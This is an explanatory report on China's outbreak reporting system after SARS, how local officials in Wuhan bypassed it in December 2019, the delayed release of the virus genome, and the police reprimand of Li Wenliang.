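| Provincial government | Health ministry | 1 hour |
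| Health ministry | State Council, if the event may have serious social effects | Immediately |

News should therefore reach the ministry within four hours through the health departments, or within nine through the territorial governments. Officials must investigate a report while passing it on, so they cannot lawfully hold it until they have checked it. The affected province must also notify its neighbors, a step that Guangdong's secrecy had prevented in January 2003.

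The regulation forbids anyone to conceal, delay or falsify a report, or to hint that someone else should. If a local government or its health department does so, the heads of both face demotion or removal. If the disease then spreads, they face dismissal, and prosecution if their conduct is a crime. A hospital that conceals cases can lose its license.

Ordinary people gained a telephone hotline and the right to report negligent local officials to higher authorities, with rewards for useful information. But that right covers only reports to the government. The regulation also lets police punish people who disrupt social order by spreading rumors during an emergency, and the article on rumors does not define "rumor." The law might therefore not protect a doctor who warned his friends instead of calling the hotline.

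### Who may tell the public

In August 2004, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) revised the 1989 infectious disease law, and the new version took effect on 1 December. The NPC's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Prevention and Treatment* (2013), which includes later amendments, lists SARS by name and allows the health ministry to add other diseases. Hospitals and centers for disease control must also report outbreaks of unknown cause. The army's health authority must report outbreaks to the ministry. This requirement addresses the missing figures from Beijing's army hospitals.

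The rules on publication changed less. In normal times the ministry publishes national figures, and provincial health departments publish their own. During an outbreak the ministry is responsible for informing the public and may authorize provincial health departments to do so. The 2003 regulation contains the same rule for emergencies. Neither provision mentions city or county health departments, or the China CDC. A province in Guangdong's position would still have needed the ministry's permission to announce an outbreak, as Guangdong did under the 1989 law. The ministry needs the State Council's approval to announce that it is applying the strictest control measures to a disease of unknown cause.

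On paper, the law is also harder on technical staff than on the leaders who might order them to keep quiet. CDC staff responsible for concealment face demotion or dismissal even if no harm follows. A local government that conceals an outbreak receives an order to correct itself and a circular criticizing it, and its leaders face personal sanctions only if the disease spreads or other serious harm follows. However, the 2003 regulation stayed in force, and it makes those leaders liable to demotion for the concealment itself.

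### From a hospital computer to Beijing

Until the mid-1980s, counties mailed monthly case totals through the city and the province to the ministry. *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014* reports that the totals took 30 to 40 days to arrive. Some areas then began using computers, but the figures still passed through every level until the direct reporting system replaced this arrangement nationwide on 1 January 2004.

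A doctor who diagnoses a listed disease gives the details to a colleague the hospital has assigned to run the system. That person enters them in a standard form, including the patient's age, sex, occupation and location, and sends it to a central database at the China CDC. *Epidemiological features and trends in the mortality rates*, a study of respiratory diseases, gives the deadline as two hours after diagnosis for the most dangerous diseases, including SARS, and 24 hours for the rest.

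CDC staff at every level can see the record immediately. *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems* (Vlieg, Fanoy and colleagues, 2017) explains that each level can analyze cases in its own territory and those below it. The old monthly totals did not show individual patients, but an epidemiologist in Beijing can now see several cases in one district on a map without asking the province for data.

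Since 2008, software has also searched the reports for unusual patterns. For common diseases, it compares recent cases with the numbers from earlier years. For rare and severe diseases, it sends an alert as soon as reports reach a fixed number, which is one for pneumonia of unknown cause. The alert goes by text message to the county CDC, whose staff check the report, investigate on site and enter their findings. Experts at the China CDC meet daily to discuss new signals.

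*For Whom the Warning System Tolls* (Liu, 2021) instead puts the threshold for unexplained pneumonia at more than five cases in one area, after which the China CDC sends its own staff. The two accounts may describe successive stages. Vlieg and colleagues interviewed experts at the China CDC, so their figure is probably better for the first alarm. If so, the first people alerted to investigate worked for an office that depended on the local government, although Beijing could see the same entry.

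*Beyond pilotitis* (Huang, Blaschke and Lucas, 2017) puts the cost of the system at about US$100 million and reports a claim that it cut average reporting time to a tenth of what it had been. The first author worked at the China CDC, so the paper is not an outside assessment. By the end of 2010 about 68,000 facilities used the system, including 97 percent of hospitals at county level and above. Coverage was thinner in the countryside, where in 2007 an estimated 29 percent of township facilities had to telephone their reports to an institution with internet access.

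### Pneumonia of unknown cause

Hospitals cannot report a new disease by name, so from 2004 they had to report any pneumonia they could not diagnose if the patient met four criteria: a fever of about 38°C or more, lung images consistent with pneumonia, a normal or low white blood cell count early in the illness, and no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics. The last criterion meant that several days passed before any reporting deadline began.

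Doctors also needed approval to report a case. *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* (Xiang, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes three steps. The doctor told a supervisor, who told the department's director if he agreed. The director decided whether to consult an expert committee, usually specialists in respiratory medicine, radiology and infection control. The committee then decided whether to enter the case. Any of these people could stop the report, and could have good medical reasons for doing so.

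An earlier paper with the same first author, *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology* (Xiang, Havers and colleagues, 2013), puts the committees later in the process. It says that doctors entered cases directly, and committees at county, city and provincial level then judged whether each one was SARS or H5N1, a bird flu that sometimes infects people. Practice may have varied, or the rules may have changed. In both accounts, experts outside the China CDC reviewed a case before the national body became involved.

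The two-hour deadline for reporting clusters also depended on expert judgment. The China CDC's *群体性不明原因疾病应急处置方案（试行）*, a trial plan for handling outbreaks of unexplained disease, defines a cluster as three or more similar cases in one place, usually within two weeks, with at least one severe or fatal case. Experts convened by a hospital at county level or above must also have failed to explain the illness. An official could therefore argue that there was no cluster to report until the experts had met and failed to explain the cases.

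Hospitals rarely used the procedure. From January 2004 to March 2013 they reported 1,016 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause nationwide, usually fewer than ten a month. Xiang and Havers's team contrasts this with a study of six hospitals, where 442 patients met the criteria in one year. The procedure did catch 39 of the 43 human cases of H5N1 that China confirmed from 2005 to 2013, which suggests that doctors used it when they already suspected bird flu.

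A 2016 trial gives a better idea of why doctors otherwise did not report cases. For three months, trained officers checked the records of 2,619 patients admitted with respiratory infections to two hospitals in Anhui province. They found that 335 met the criteria, but none appeared in the national system. The officers then held 307 interviews with the doctors responsible. In 76 percent of them, the doctors said they had not known the procedure existed, and in only one did a doctor complain that reporting was too complex. The last national training for doctors was in 2008.

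Political pressure does not explain these results, since nobody had an outbreak to hide. The approvals still did some harm. One patient's case met the definition, passed every stage inside the hospital and reached the local CDC. The laboratory found no flu virus, and the case never entered the national system. But local experts were also supplying a filter that the system needed. Xiang and colleagues found the definition so broad that full compliance would have produced hundreds of thousands of reports a year and overwhelmed the laboratories.

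### H7N9 in 2013

On 31 March 2013 China notified WHO of the first human infection with H7N9, another bird flu. By 3 May, laboratories had confirmed 127 cases in ten provinces and municipalities, and 24 of the patients had died.

As in 2003, the NPC session that March installed a new government, and the announcement came only after it had closed. The timing looks suspicious, but the testing rules offer an innocent explanation for a late discovery. Until 31 March, laboratories had to test samples from unexplained pneumonia only for H5N1, SARS and, from October 2012, the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). If they found none of these in a single patient, they could record a "disease of other unknown cause" and stop testing, so a case of H7N9 could be missed without anyone hiding it.

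Showing that officials waited until the NPC session ended would require evidence that they knew about the virus during the session. The timing alone is weak evidence, because the NPC met every March in those years and any disease announced at the end of the month would have followed a session.

Soon after the announcement, the authorities required H7N9 tests on every reported case, sent samples straight to local or provincial CDCs without waiting for the expert committees, and dropped the requirement that antibiotics fail first. In the five weeks from 30 March, hospitals reported 1,118 cases of unexplained pneumonia, more than in the previous nine years. Xiang and colleagues think the simpler procedure probably contributed to the increase. Publicity must have helped too, since doctors now knew what to look for.

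Reporting remained uneven. The ten affected provinces and municipalities reported 90 percent of the cases, although more than half the population lived elsewhere and most of the reported patients did not have H7N9. In Jiangsu, 74 percent of reported patients tested positive, compared with 4 percent in neighboring Shanghai. The most likely reason is that doctors in some provinces tested patients first and reported mainly the positive ones. The surge in reports also strained the laboratories. The authorities then restored the old approval requirements, and reporting fell again.

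Disclosure did lead to action. Shanghai closed its live-poultry markets on 6 April, and Nanjing and Hangzhou soon followed. Across the three cities, cases found through the pneumonia system fell from 31 in the week before closure to two in the second week after it. Guo (2020), in *Coronavirus*, quotes Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy director of the China CDC, as saying that the system "did well for the avian flu and plague". She had helped to set it up, so she is not impartial, but the record partly supports her. In November 2019, the China CDC told the public about pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases. However, plague was already a listed disease, and doctors could recognise it as serious without a committee's judgment.

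### Warnings and confidence, 2018 and 2019

Xi Jinping, the party leader, called in January 2018 for vigilance against diseases such as SARS. The NPC's Standing Committee then inspected how eight provinces and regions were enforcing the infectious disease law. According to Yang, the inspection report openly described weak local CDCs, unstable funding, outdated legal provisions and poor coordination between departments. These were mostly problems of money and organization. Yang's summary does not mention local leaders who might not want outbreak reports to reach Beijing.

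In July 2019 more than 8,200 officials took part in an online drill. In the scenario, a traveler arrived from abroad with a fever and set off temperature monitors, and the officials had to trace the other passengers, contain the virus and notify Beijing. According to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald in 2020, the China CDC held the drill and described it as the largest of its kind since SARS. Yang writes that the National Health Commission, to which the China CDC belonged, held it, and describes the imaginary disease as a novel coronavirus.

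The scenario tested whether officials could report quickly when they were trying to. The disease came from abroad and a machine detected it, so no mayor in the exercise had to admit to an outbreak that began in his own city.

Guo reports that Gao Fu, the director of the China CDC, told journalists in March 2019 that a virus might emerge at any time but would not cause another epidemic on the scale of SARS. The NZ Herald quotes him as saying in a speech that year that "there'll never be another Sars incident", thanks to the surveillance system. He had reason to be confident that the system could transmit reports quickly, but much less reason to be confident that hospitals would report a new pneumonia, since the China CDC's own staff had found in 2016 that two hospitals reported none of their qualifying patients. In early December 2019, a deputy director of Hubei's CDC was still urging local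 officials to make the province "number one nationwide" in the quality of its disease information.

### What the reforms left to local leaders

The new rules explicitly preserved local control. The 2004 law requires hospitals and CDCs to report according to "the principle of territorial control", and makes local governments pay for routine disease control in their areas. The Ministry of Health's *突发公共卫生事件与传染病疫情监测信息报告管理办法* (2006), the detailed rules on reporting first issued in November 2003, puts local health departments in charge of supervising reports from their own territory. The department supervising a hospital's reports therefore answered to the mayor, whom those reports might embarrass.

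The New York Times found that hospitals often came to defer to local health authorities before reporting a troublesome infection, apparently to avoid surprising local leaders. The direct reporting system made this deference unnecessary but did not stop it, because hospitals still depended on the same local officials after filing a report.

The China CDC still could not inform the public when a local government kept silent. Liu describes it as one of about a hundred organizations under the National Health Commission. The commission could authorize provincial health departments to publish information, but those departments also answered to provincial leaders. In December 2019, local officials in Wuhan kept early cases out of the direct reporting system. Legislators did not finish revising the infectious disease law until 2025.

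## Wuhan, December 2019: the reporting system is bypassed

Several hospitals, local CDCs and laboratories knew about the new pneumonia in Wuhan before the head of the China CDC did. They passed on what they knew by telephone, by email and in person, and the first cases did not appear in the direct reporting system until 3 January 2020. Once the news reached Beijing, national bodies also withheld information, most importantly the genome of the virus.

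### Zhang Jixian's seven patients

Chinese authorities say the first known patient fell ill on 8 December 2019, although the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* notes that doctors at a Wuhan hospital later put the earliest symptoms at 1 December. The China CDC eventually counted 104 cases and 15 deaths for that month, according to political scientist Dali Yang's *China's early warning system didn't work on covid-19. Here's the story* (Good Authority, 2020). At the time, in the middle of flu season, doctors saw only scattered patients with high fevers and damaged lungs.

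Zhang Jixian headed the respiratory department at a hospital near the Huanan seafood market. On 26 December an elderly couple came to her with fever and cough. *Who Was the First Doctor to Report the COVID-19 Outbreak in Wuhan* (Li, Cui and Zhang, 2020) explains that she had investigated suspected SARS cases in 2003 and saw that the couple's lung scans did not look like ordinary viral pneumonia. She insisted on scanning their son, whose lungs were also abnormal. She reasoned that three members of one family were unlikely to fall ill together unless the disease was infectious.

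The next day she told her hospital, which told the CDC of Jianghan district, and the district sent staff to investigate. The hospital had met its obligations under the rules written after SARS. It is less clear whether anyone had to tell Beijing that day, since a reportable cluster had to include a severe case and the family had not yet spent days on antibiotics without improving.

That excuse was much weaker by 29 December, when Zhang Jixian reported four more patients who all worked at the market. Health officials moved six of her seven patients to Jinyintan, the city's infectious disease hospital, and the Wuhan CDC organized a team of experts. Doctors elsewhere in the city were also calling their local CDCs, which had counted 25 cases by 30 December.

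*Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses Between Novel Coronavirus Disease 2019* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) counts 20 days from the first patient's admission to the hospital report of 27 December, compared with six days for H7N9 bird flu in Shanghai in 2013. The 20-day figure probably exaggerates the delay, because the paper assumes that the Wuhan patient entered hospital on the day the illness began.

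### A coronavirus, by telephone

Doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital had meanwhile sent samples to commercial laboratories. One patient, a 65-year-old deliveryman who worked at the market, entered the hospital on 18 December and quickly got worse. On 24 December his doctors sent fluid from his lungs to Vision Medicals, a genomics company in Guangzhou. Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) reports that the company telephoned on 27 December, instead of sending its usual written result, to say that the patient had a new coronavirus.

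By then Vision Medicals had most of the genome and could see that the virus closely resembled SARS. It shared its data with the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, a state institute in Beijing. An anonymous online post, apparently by an employee, said executives visited Wuhan over the next few days and discussed the findings with hospital and disease-control officials. The Associated Press' *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020) independently confirmed that the company gave its data to Wuhan officials and to the academy. The academy therefore had strong evidence of a new SARS-like virus about three days before the director of the China CDC heard of the outbreak.

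BGI, a much larger genomics company, received a sample from another patient on 26 December and finished sequencing it on the 29th. It found a new coronavirus about 80 percent similar to the one that causes SARS. A source at BGI told Caixin that the company did not know at the time that many people were ill. A Wuhan hospital sent BGI at least 30 samples from pneumonia patients in December, and three of them contained the new coronavirus. Only the first of the three had tested positive by the 29th, so the source's statement is plausible for that date.

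On 30 December, CapitalBio, a laboratory in Beijing, mistakenly reported that a 41-year-old man with no connection to the market had tested positive for SARS. Ai Fen and Li Wenliang, two doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital, passed the report to colleagues and former classmates, and both were later reprimanded for doing so. The report reached the public within hours, alarming people and giving them roughly the right warning, while the correct findings stayed with officials and specialists.

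### The notices of 30 December

At 3:10 that afternoon, the Wuhan health commission sent hospitals an urgent notice about pneumonia cases linked to the market. The commission told them to count all such patients from the past week and email it the figures by 4:00. A second notice, sent at 6:50 p.m., covered treatment and told hospitals to report further cases to the district CDCs and the commission. National investigators later found that someone had leaked each notice online within 12 minutes.

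The notices show that city officials could collect reports very quickly when they wanted to. But the commission asked for the reports to be emailed to itself, so city officials had the figures before anyone in Beijing could see them. Yanzhong Huang points out in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak* that the commission also forbade anyone to release information about treatment without approval.

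Gao Fu, the director of the China CDC, saw the leaked notices that evening while looking through online group chats. According to Good Authority, he was alarmed to find nothing about the cases in the national system. He called the head of the Wuhan CDC, learned that the number of patients was well above the reporting threshold, and alerted health ministry leaders. NZ Herald attributes a similar account to Hua Sheng, an economist who has defended the China CDC, and says Gao declined to answer questions. But the story is more credible because the China CDC said in its announcements that it had "learned of" the outbreak and avoided saying that Wuhan had notified it.

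### The first bulletin and the closing of the market

The ministry's first experts reached Wuhan on the morning of 31 December. Reporters had also seen the notices by then. Yicai, a financial news service, confirmed them by calling the city health commission's public hotline and published a story at 10:16 a.m. The commission posted its first bulletin at 1:38 p.m. It reported 27 cases linked to the market, seven of them serious, and said that investigators had found no obvious spread between people. Ministry officials later said that they had ordered Wuhan to make the announcement. The announcement also followed a leak and press reports, so it is impossible to know when the city would have disclosed the outbreak on its own.

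China was slower to notify WHO than the usual date of 31 December suggests. WHO's headquarters learned of the outbreak that day from ProMED, an American website that collects early reports of disease. A user had posted a translation of Yicai's story there 39 minutes before the city issued its bulletin. WHO then asked China to verify the report, making a formal request on 1 January. International rules give a government 24 hours to answer such a request, but China replied on 3 January, reporting 44 cases and no deaths. The rules also require governments to notify WHO on their own initiative, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that China may not have done so.

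In his 2026 paper, Yang describes a New Year's Eve meeting at which officials in Wuhan reviewed clinical, epidemiological and genetic findings, then decided to close the market and begin an emergency program. The Jianghan district government shut the market before 6 a.m. the next day. If the virus came only from animals on sale there, closing it was a sensible way to stop the outbreak.

Workers disinfected the market before scientists could sample it properly. Vendors said the spraying began by 30 December, before the team from Beijing arrived. A later Associated Press investigation, *Toxic*, blames the visiting officials for deciding to disinfect before sampling. It cites a deleted interview in which a senior China CDC official said Liang Wannian, a national health official, gave the order. Local workers may have started the job and national officials continued it. The China CDC collected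 515 samples from the market on 1 January, but apparently none from animals.

Local health workers also followed the patients' contacts. By 5 January they had more than 160 under observation and had found no infections, according to *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections*. This seemed to confirm that the disease did not spread easily, but the evidence was weak because the China CDC had not yet designed test kits for the virus.

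### Why the cases were not in the system

Some doctors said afterwards that they had not known how to report a disease that was not on the standard list. This is plausible, because few doctors in the 2016 Anhui trial had heard of the procedure for pneumonia of unknown cause.

The local CDCs, however, knew the procedure. Their staff worked with the direct reporting system, and the health authorities regularly held meetings to train disease-control officials to spot unexplained pneumonia, most recently in October 2019. Yet these offices collected 25 cases without making sure that hospitals entered them in the system.

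The better explanation is that local health officials wanted to approve each case first, and hospitals let them. NZ Herald cites a leaked report from Wuhan Central Hospital on how this worked. On 3 January, a district CDC official told the doctor in charge of reporting infections that this was a special disease and that the hospital should report it only after superiors gave notice. The doctor could still have entered the cases into the computer, but hospitals had long deferred to local health offices over troublesome infections, and this was an explicit instruction.

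Dali Yang told the same reporters that the local health administration had clearly chosen not to use the system and was trying to deal with the problem inside the province. Shao Yiming, a virologist at the China CDC, thought that leaders in Wuhan expected the outbreak to fade like earlier bursts of bird flu. If so, they may have concealed the disease because they believed it was minor and the outbreak would end before anyone in Beijing needed to know.

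Hospitals could enter cases in the system without local officials' permission, but local officials could still remove them afterwards. China CDC officials said that Wuhan reported some cases through the system from 3 to 10 January, but the city's criteria excluded most suspected patients. On 9 January, provincial health officials reportedly deleted two cases that Zhongnan Hospital had submitted. Huang writes that the system stopped working for this outbreak from 10 to 24 January.

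### The genome

Chinese laboratories identified the virus much faster than they had identified SARS or H7N9. Other scientists needed its genetic sequence to develop tests and vaccines, but several laboratories had the sequence well before anyone published it.

| Date | Laboratory | What it had | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 December | Vision Medicals | Most of the genome | The company told the hospital, Wuhan officials and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences |
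| 28 December | Ren Lili's group at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences | A sequence nearly identical to the one published later | Ren sent it to GenBank, an American database, which never published it |
| 29 December | BGI | The genome of a new coronavirus | Results from further samples reached the Wuhan health commission around 1 January |
| 2 January | Wuhan Institute of Virology | The full genome | The institute published it around 12 January |
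| 3 January | China CDC | The full genome | The China CDC published it around 12 January |
| 5 January | Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences | The full genome | The academy published it around 12 January |
| 5 January | Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai | The full genome | His team published it on 11 January |

Ren's attempt became public only in 2024, when Republicans in the US House of Representatives released documents about it. The South China Morning Post's *China delayed publication of Covid-19 gene sequence in early days of pandemic* cites a letter in which the US health department confirmed how closely her sequence matched the later one. Mueller's *Before the coronavirus pandemic, overlooked clues from Chinese scientists* reports that GenBank asked Ren for technical details three days after she submitted the sequence. It received no reply and automatically deleted the entry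 from its queue on 16 January.

American officials could also have noticed the sequence, but GenBank screens submissions largely by computer, and nobody was yet looking for a new coronavirus. Ren did not answer GenBank's request, possibly because Chinese authorities restricted publication within days of it, but nobody has shown that this was the reason.

An anonymous employee of a genomics company told Caixin that an official at the Hubei health commission telephoned on 1 January and ordered the company to stop testing samples from Wuhan, destroy those it had and keep the results secret. The employee is the only source for this order. On 3 January the national health ministry told laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them to designated institutions, which it did not name, and forbade them to publish anything about the disease without permission. This order is better documented, since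 both Caixin and the Associated Press saw it.

Ministry officials later explained that they wanted to keep a dangerous virus in safe laboratories, and that they had asked four state laboratories to identify it at the same time so that the results would be reliable. Safety is a good reason to move samples, but not to withhold a sequence, which cannot infect anybody. The concern about accuracy is more serious, given the mistaken chlamydia announcement of 2003, but three state laboratories had full sequences to compare by 5 January.

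Another possible reason, according to people inside the system who spoke to the Associated Press, is that China CDC researchers wanted to publish first because the agency promoted staff for papers in prestigious journals. Experts at the agency also said they did not trust the Wuhan Institute of Virology's result and had to check it. A similar rivalry over samples had slowed work on SARS.

### Zhang Yongzhen's release

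Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist at Fudan University in Shanghai, received samples from Wuhan Central Hospital on 3 January, the day of the national order. His team had sequenced the virus's genome two days later. He submitted the genome to GenBank, where it was pending review. He also told the health ministry that the virus resembled SARS and probably spread through the respiratory tract. His center recommended precautions in public places.

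The China CDC could not warn the public itself. It raised its internal emergency level around 6 January but kept this secret, even from many of its own staff. State media announced the new coronavirus on 9 January, a day after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, but the ministry still did not release the genome.

The delay held up the identification of a case in Thailand. On 8 January airport officers in Bangkok stopped a sick traveler from Wuhan, and by the next day a Thai scientist, Supaporn Wacharapluesadee, had part of the genetic sequence of the traveler's virus. She found no match for it because China had not published a sequence. On 11 January Zhang Yongzhen's team posted its sequence on an open website for virologists, and hers matched it completely. The state laboratories then worked overnight to get their own sequences approved and published. The Associated Press estimated from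 later infection data that about 600 people caught the virus in the week after the three state laboratories had finished sequencing.

Most accounts say that health authorities closed Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory for "rectification" on 12 January, and people familiar with the matter said his release of the genome had angered China CDC officials. The Associated Press later reported, based on previously undisclosed emails and documents, that China's top health official ordered the closure on 6 January, the day after Zhang warned the ministry. Officials may have ordered the closure on 6 January and enforced it on 12 January. If the earlier date is right, the authorities acted against Zhang before he published anything, and he released the genome in spite of them. Official Chinese chronologies leave out his team's work.

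### Who reported when

Hubei says its CDC and Wuhan's sent the information to Beijing on time at the end of December. To support this, the province gave Zhang Jixian a merit award on 4 February for getting her hospital to report the cases on 29 December. Feng Zijian, a deputy director of the China CDC, said the direct reporting system was "not activated that expeditiously". Good Authority argues that the award undermines Hubei's case because it draws attention to earlier patients whom nobody had reported in real time.

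Both accounts may be partly true. Hubei may well have informed Beijing by telephone or letter on 30 or 31 December, while nothing was entered in the direct reporting system. Huang thinks disease surveillance appeared to work at this stage, because national authorities knew of the outbreak by the end of the month. That view is generous to Wuhan, given that Gao found out from a leak. But the China CDC has an interest in dating the failure to the days before it was involved.

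If Wuhan had entered its cases in the reporting system on 27 December, Beijing would have learned of them only about three days earlier, yet officials did not confirm that the virus passed between people until 20 January. Yang argues that the rest of the delay arose because officials and experts, who had plenty of data by the new year, read it too narrowly and assumed that patients had caught the disease from animals at the market. Zhang Jixian's first three patients had no link to the market, and neither did the man CapitalBio tested. On 30 December, provincial and city investigators noted that several members of one family were ill but still concluded that there were no clusters.

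In an interview with Peaple, Yang added that some leading experts had wanted a narrow definition because a broader one would have required too many tests during the flu season. This was an ordinary scientific trade-off that the experts got wrong, but it is hard to separate from the politics because the narrow definition also suited officials who wanted a low case count. *Wuhan*, Cheng's (2026) review of Yang's book, summarizes Yang's view as being that officials followed routines that put stability first, and so did not challenge the experts' mistaken assumptions. This view explains more of the evidence than either official version, but it does not explain the order of 3 January, which restricted what experts could publish regardless of what they believed about the market.

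Wuhan's two sessions opened on 6 January, after local officials had kept the first cases out of the reporting system and both orders about samples had gone out. But the city was already preparing for the sessions in late December, and Yang told Peaple that the season gave officials a strong incentive to put bad news aside without being told to. That could explain what Wuhan and Hubei did. It is less convincing for the health ministry, whose order applied to laboratories across the country and came two months before the NPC was due to meet.

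## The reprimand of Li Wenliang

On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan gave Li Wenliang a letter of reprimand accusing him of making untrue statements online. The health ministry barred laboratories from publishing anything about the new disease the same day. Li was a 34-year-old eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital and a member of the Communist Party. He had warned former classmates in a private chat group and was not trying to reach the public, unlike Jiang Yanyong, who gave a signed statement to the press in 2003.

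English-language accounts often overstate what the police did. Poynter, an American journalism institute, used the headline *China arrested 8 for spreading ‘hoaxes’*, and Air University's *Wuhan Public Security Bureau Warning Letter to Dr. Li Wenliang* (2020) states that police "detained" Li. The fullest official record is the report of an investigation by the National Supervisory Commission, the state's top anti-corruption agency. Xinhua (2020) published the full report on 19 March. According to the investigators, Li went to the police station with a colleague, left after about an hour and kept working until he fell ill.

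### From Ai Fen's phone to Li's classmates

Ai Fen headed the emergency department at Li's hospital but did not know him. In a March 2020 interview with *People*, a Chinese state-owned magazine, she described her part in the events. Science Integrity Digest (2020), a blog, posted an English translation while copies were disappearing from Chinese social media.

Soon after 4 p.m. on 30 December, a colleague showed Ai the laboratory report that mistakenly identified SARS. The report included a note that the SARS virus is highly contagious and spreads through droplets at close range. Ai telephoned the hospital's public health and infection offices, then stopped the head of the respiratory department as he passed her door. She also circled the words "SARS coronavirus" in red and sent a photograph of the report to a former classmate and to the doctors in her department.

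The report reached Li in about ninety minutes, when a colleague messaged him at around 5:30 p.m. At 5:43 Li wrote to his medical school classmates on WeChat, China's main messaging app. He said that seven confirmed SARS patients from the Huanan seafood market were in isolation at his hospital, and attached a picture of the laboratory result and an 11-second video of a lung scan. At 6:42 he added that tests had confirmed a coronavirus and that its type was still being identified. He asked his classmates to keep the news within the group but to have their families take precautions.

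Li was wrong that the disease was SARS, and nobody had confirmed seven cases of it. His evidence probably came from two different patients. Ai had sent another doctor an 11-second scan of a market patient at midday, but the man with the positive test had no connection to the market. Li was right, however, that a dangerous coronavirus was causing pneumonia in Wuhan and that people should protect themselves. The difference between SARS and a close relative of it hardly mattered to a doctor deciding whether to wear a mask. Li's second message also partly corrected the first within an hour.

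Screenshots of the messages spread online that evening, along with the two leaked notices from the city health commission. Li's username included his name, city and specialty, so he was easy to find.

### The hospital acts before the police

Ai recalled that at 10:20 that night the hospital relayed an instruction from the health commission. Staff were not to release information about the pneumonia, and the authorities would hold responsible anyone whose leak caused a panic. The hospital repeated the warning about an hour later.

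Hospital managers questioned Li on the morning of 31 December and told him the next day to write a statement. *On the Third Anniversary of the Passing of Dr. Li Wenliang* (Barmé and Goldkorn, 2023) contains Barmé's translation of the statement, a formal self-criticism of the kind the party has required of its members since the 1940s. Li confessed that he lacked the political awareness expected of a party member. He quoted the rule that health authorities announce outbreaks and concluded that, as an individual, he had no right to release such information, let alone inaccurate information.

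That conclusion followed closely from the rules written after SARS, which did not clearly protect doctors who warned their colleagues. Legislators revisited this gap only after the epidemic.

Ai's case shows this better than Li's, because she had already told the responsible offices in her hospital. Its disciplinary office still summoned her on the morning of 2 January. A manager accused her of spreading rumors and complained that the hospital's leaders could no longer hold their heads up at meetings. She had to tell more than 200 people in her department, one by one, to say nothing about the pneumonia, even to their spouses, and to do it only in person or by telephone, presumably so that nobody could leak another screenshot.

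### The police notice about eight people

The Wuhan police had already announced on 1 January that they had summoned eight other people for publishing and forwarding false information "without verification", in the translation by Radio Free Asia (2020). The police promised "zero tolerance", and CCTV, the state broadcaster, aired the announcement across the country, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA, an American television station. Doctors far from Wuhan could therefore learn that talking about the pneumonia was risky before they knew much about the disease.

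The police did not identify the eight or describe what they had posted. Many accounts include Li among them, but the dates fit poorly. The notice described summonses that had already happened, and the investigators record only Li's visit of 3 January. The South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus ‘rumour’ crackdown by Wuhan police slammed by China’s top court* cites a Beijing newspaper's report that police summoned Li twice. An earlier summons would explain the discrepancy, but the official record does not confirm one.

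Ai was not one of the eight, and the police never reprimanded her. In February, two more doctors told reporters that police had reprimanded them for trying to warn others, according to Caixin's *More Wuhan Doctors Say They Faced Official Backlash Over Virus Warnings* (2020).

Criticism of the police came from within the state before Li died. In late January the Supreme People's Court published an article by a judge who argued that the authorities should have tolerated the messages even though they were not fully accurate. He wrote that if the public had believed the "rumour", they might have started wearing masks and avoided the market. The court acknowledged that it had no say over such police punishments. The Wuhan police replied the next day that they had not warned, detained or fined the eight, and had only summoned them for a talk.

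### The letter of 3 January

Li arrived at the Zhongnan Road police station at about 1:30 p.m. and left at about 2:30, according to the investigators. His mother said in a video published by Pear Video that police had summoned him in the middle of the night. She may have been mistaken or meant an earlier summons.

The advocacy group Human Rights in China has translated the letter. In it, the police accused Li of making an untrue statement about seven SARS cases and told him that his behavior "seriously disrupts social order". They asked whether he would stop, and he wrote "Yes". They warned that he would be punished under the law if he refused to repent and continued, and asked whether he understood. He wrote "Understood" and put a fingerprint beside each answer.

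The letter cited the public security penalties law but no particular article. The Library of Congress' *FALQs* (2020) identifies article 25 as the relevant one. It allows up to ten days' detention, a fine or both for intentionally disturbing public order by spreading rumors. Li had asked for discretion, which makes it hard to establish that he intended to disturb public order. The law lets police impose warnings, fines, detention and the loss of a license, but does not list reprimands as a penalty. The other laws that let police issue reprimands cover cases such as juvenile offenders and petitioners.

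This informality favored the police. To impose a formal penalty, they would have had to follow set procedures and issue a decision that Li could challenge. But the Supreme People's Court appears to have held in other cases that a police reprimand is not an administrative penalty, so recipients cannot appeal. Chinese lawyers objected that a reprimand letter either amounts to a warning or is a new kind of penalty, because it causes distress and damages the recipient's reputation.

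The police also used a poor standard to judge whether Li's message was true. According to the investigators, the police relied partly on the health commission's first bulletin, which came out on 31 December, a day after he sent the message. The bulletin soon proved more misleading than Li's message.

Neither the letter nor Li's self-criticism mentions Wuhan's two sessions, which opened three days after he signed the letter. Both refer to public order, and the self-criticism also emphasizes panic and the harm to the government's work. In Jiang's secondhand account of 2003, by contrast, health officials said they kept silent because of the two sessions. The Wuhan meetings may still have made officials there more anxious about disorder, but the letter and self-criticism do not show this.

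### What other doctors could say

Ai's interview is the most detailed evidence of how the restrictions worked inside a hospital. She had her staff wear masks from 1 January. When some doctors asked for isolation gowns, managers refused because the gowns might cause panic, so she told staff to wear them under their white coats. On 11 January, after the first nurse in her department fell ill, managers held an emergency meeting and ordered the nurse's record changed from possible viral pneumonia to only scattered infection in both lungs. Five days later, a deputy head of the hospital told a meeting that certain senior doctors should stop scaring people.

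Doctors kept talking in private. WNYC's *Critics Say China Has Suppressed And Censored Information In Coronavirus Outbreak* describes a gastroenterologist who heard from colleagues that the disease was spreading between people three weeks before officials confirmed it on 20 January. But private warnings reached only doctors who knew the people sharing them. Ai said nobody would have gone to tell Jiang Xueqing, a busy breast surgeon at the hospital, to wear a mask. Jiang died of COVID-19 on 1 March.

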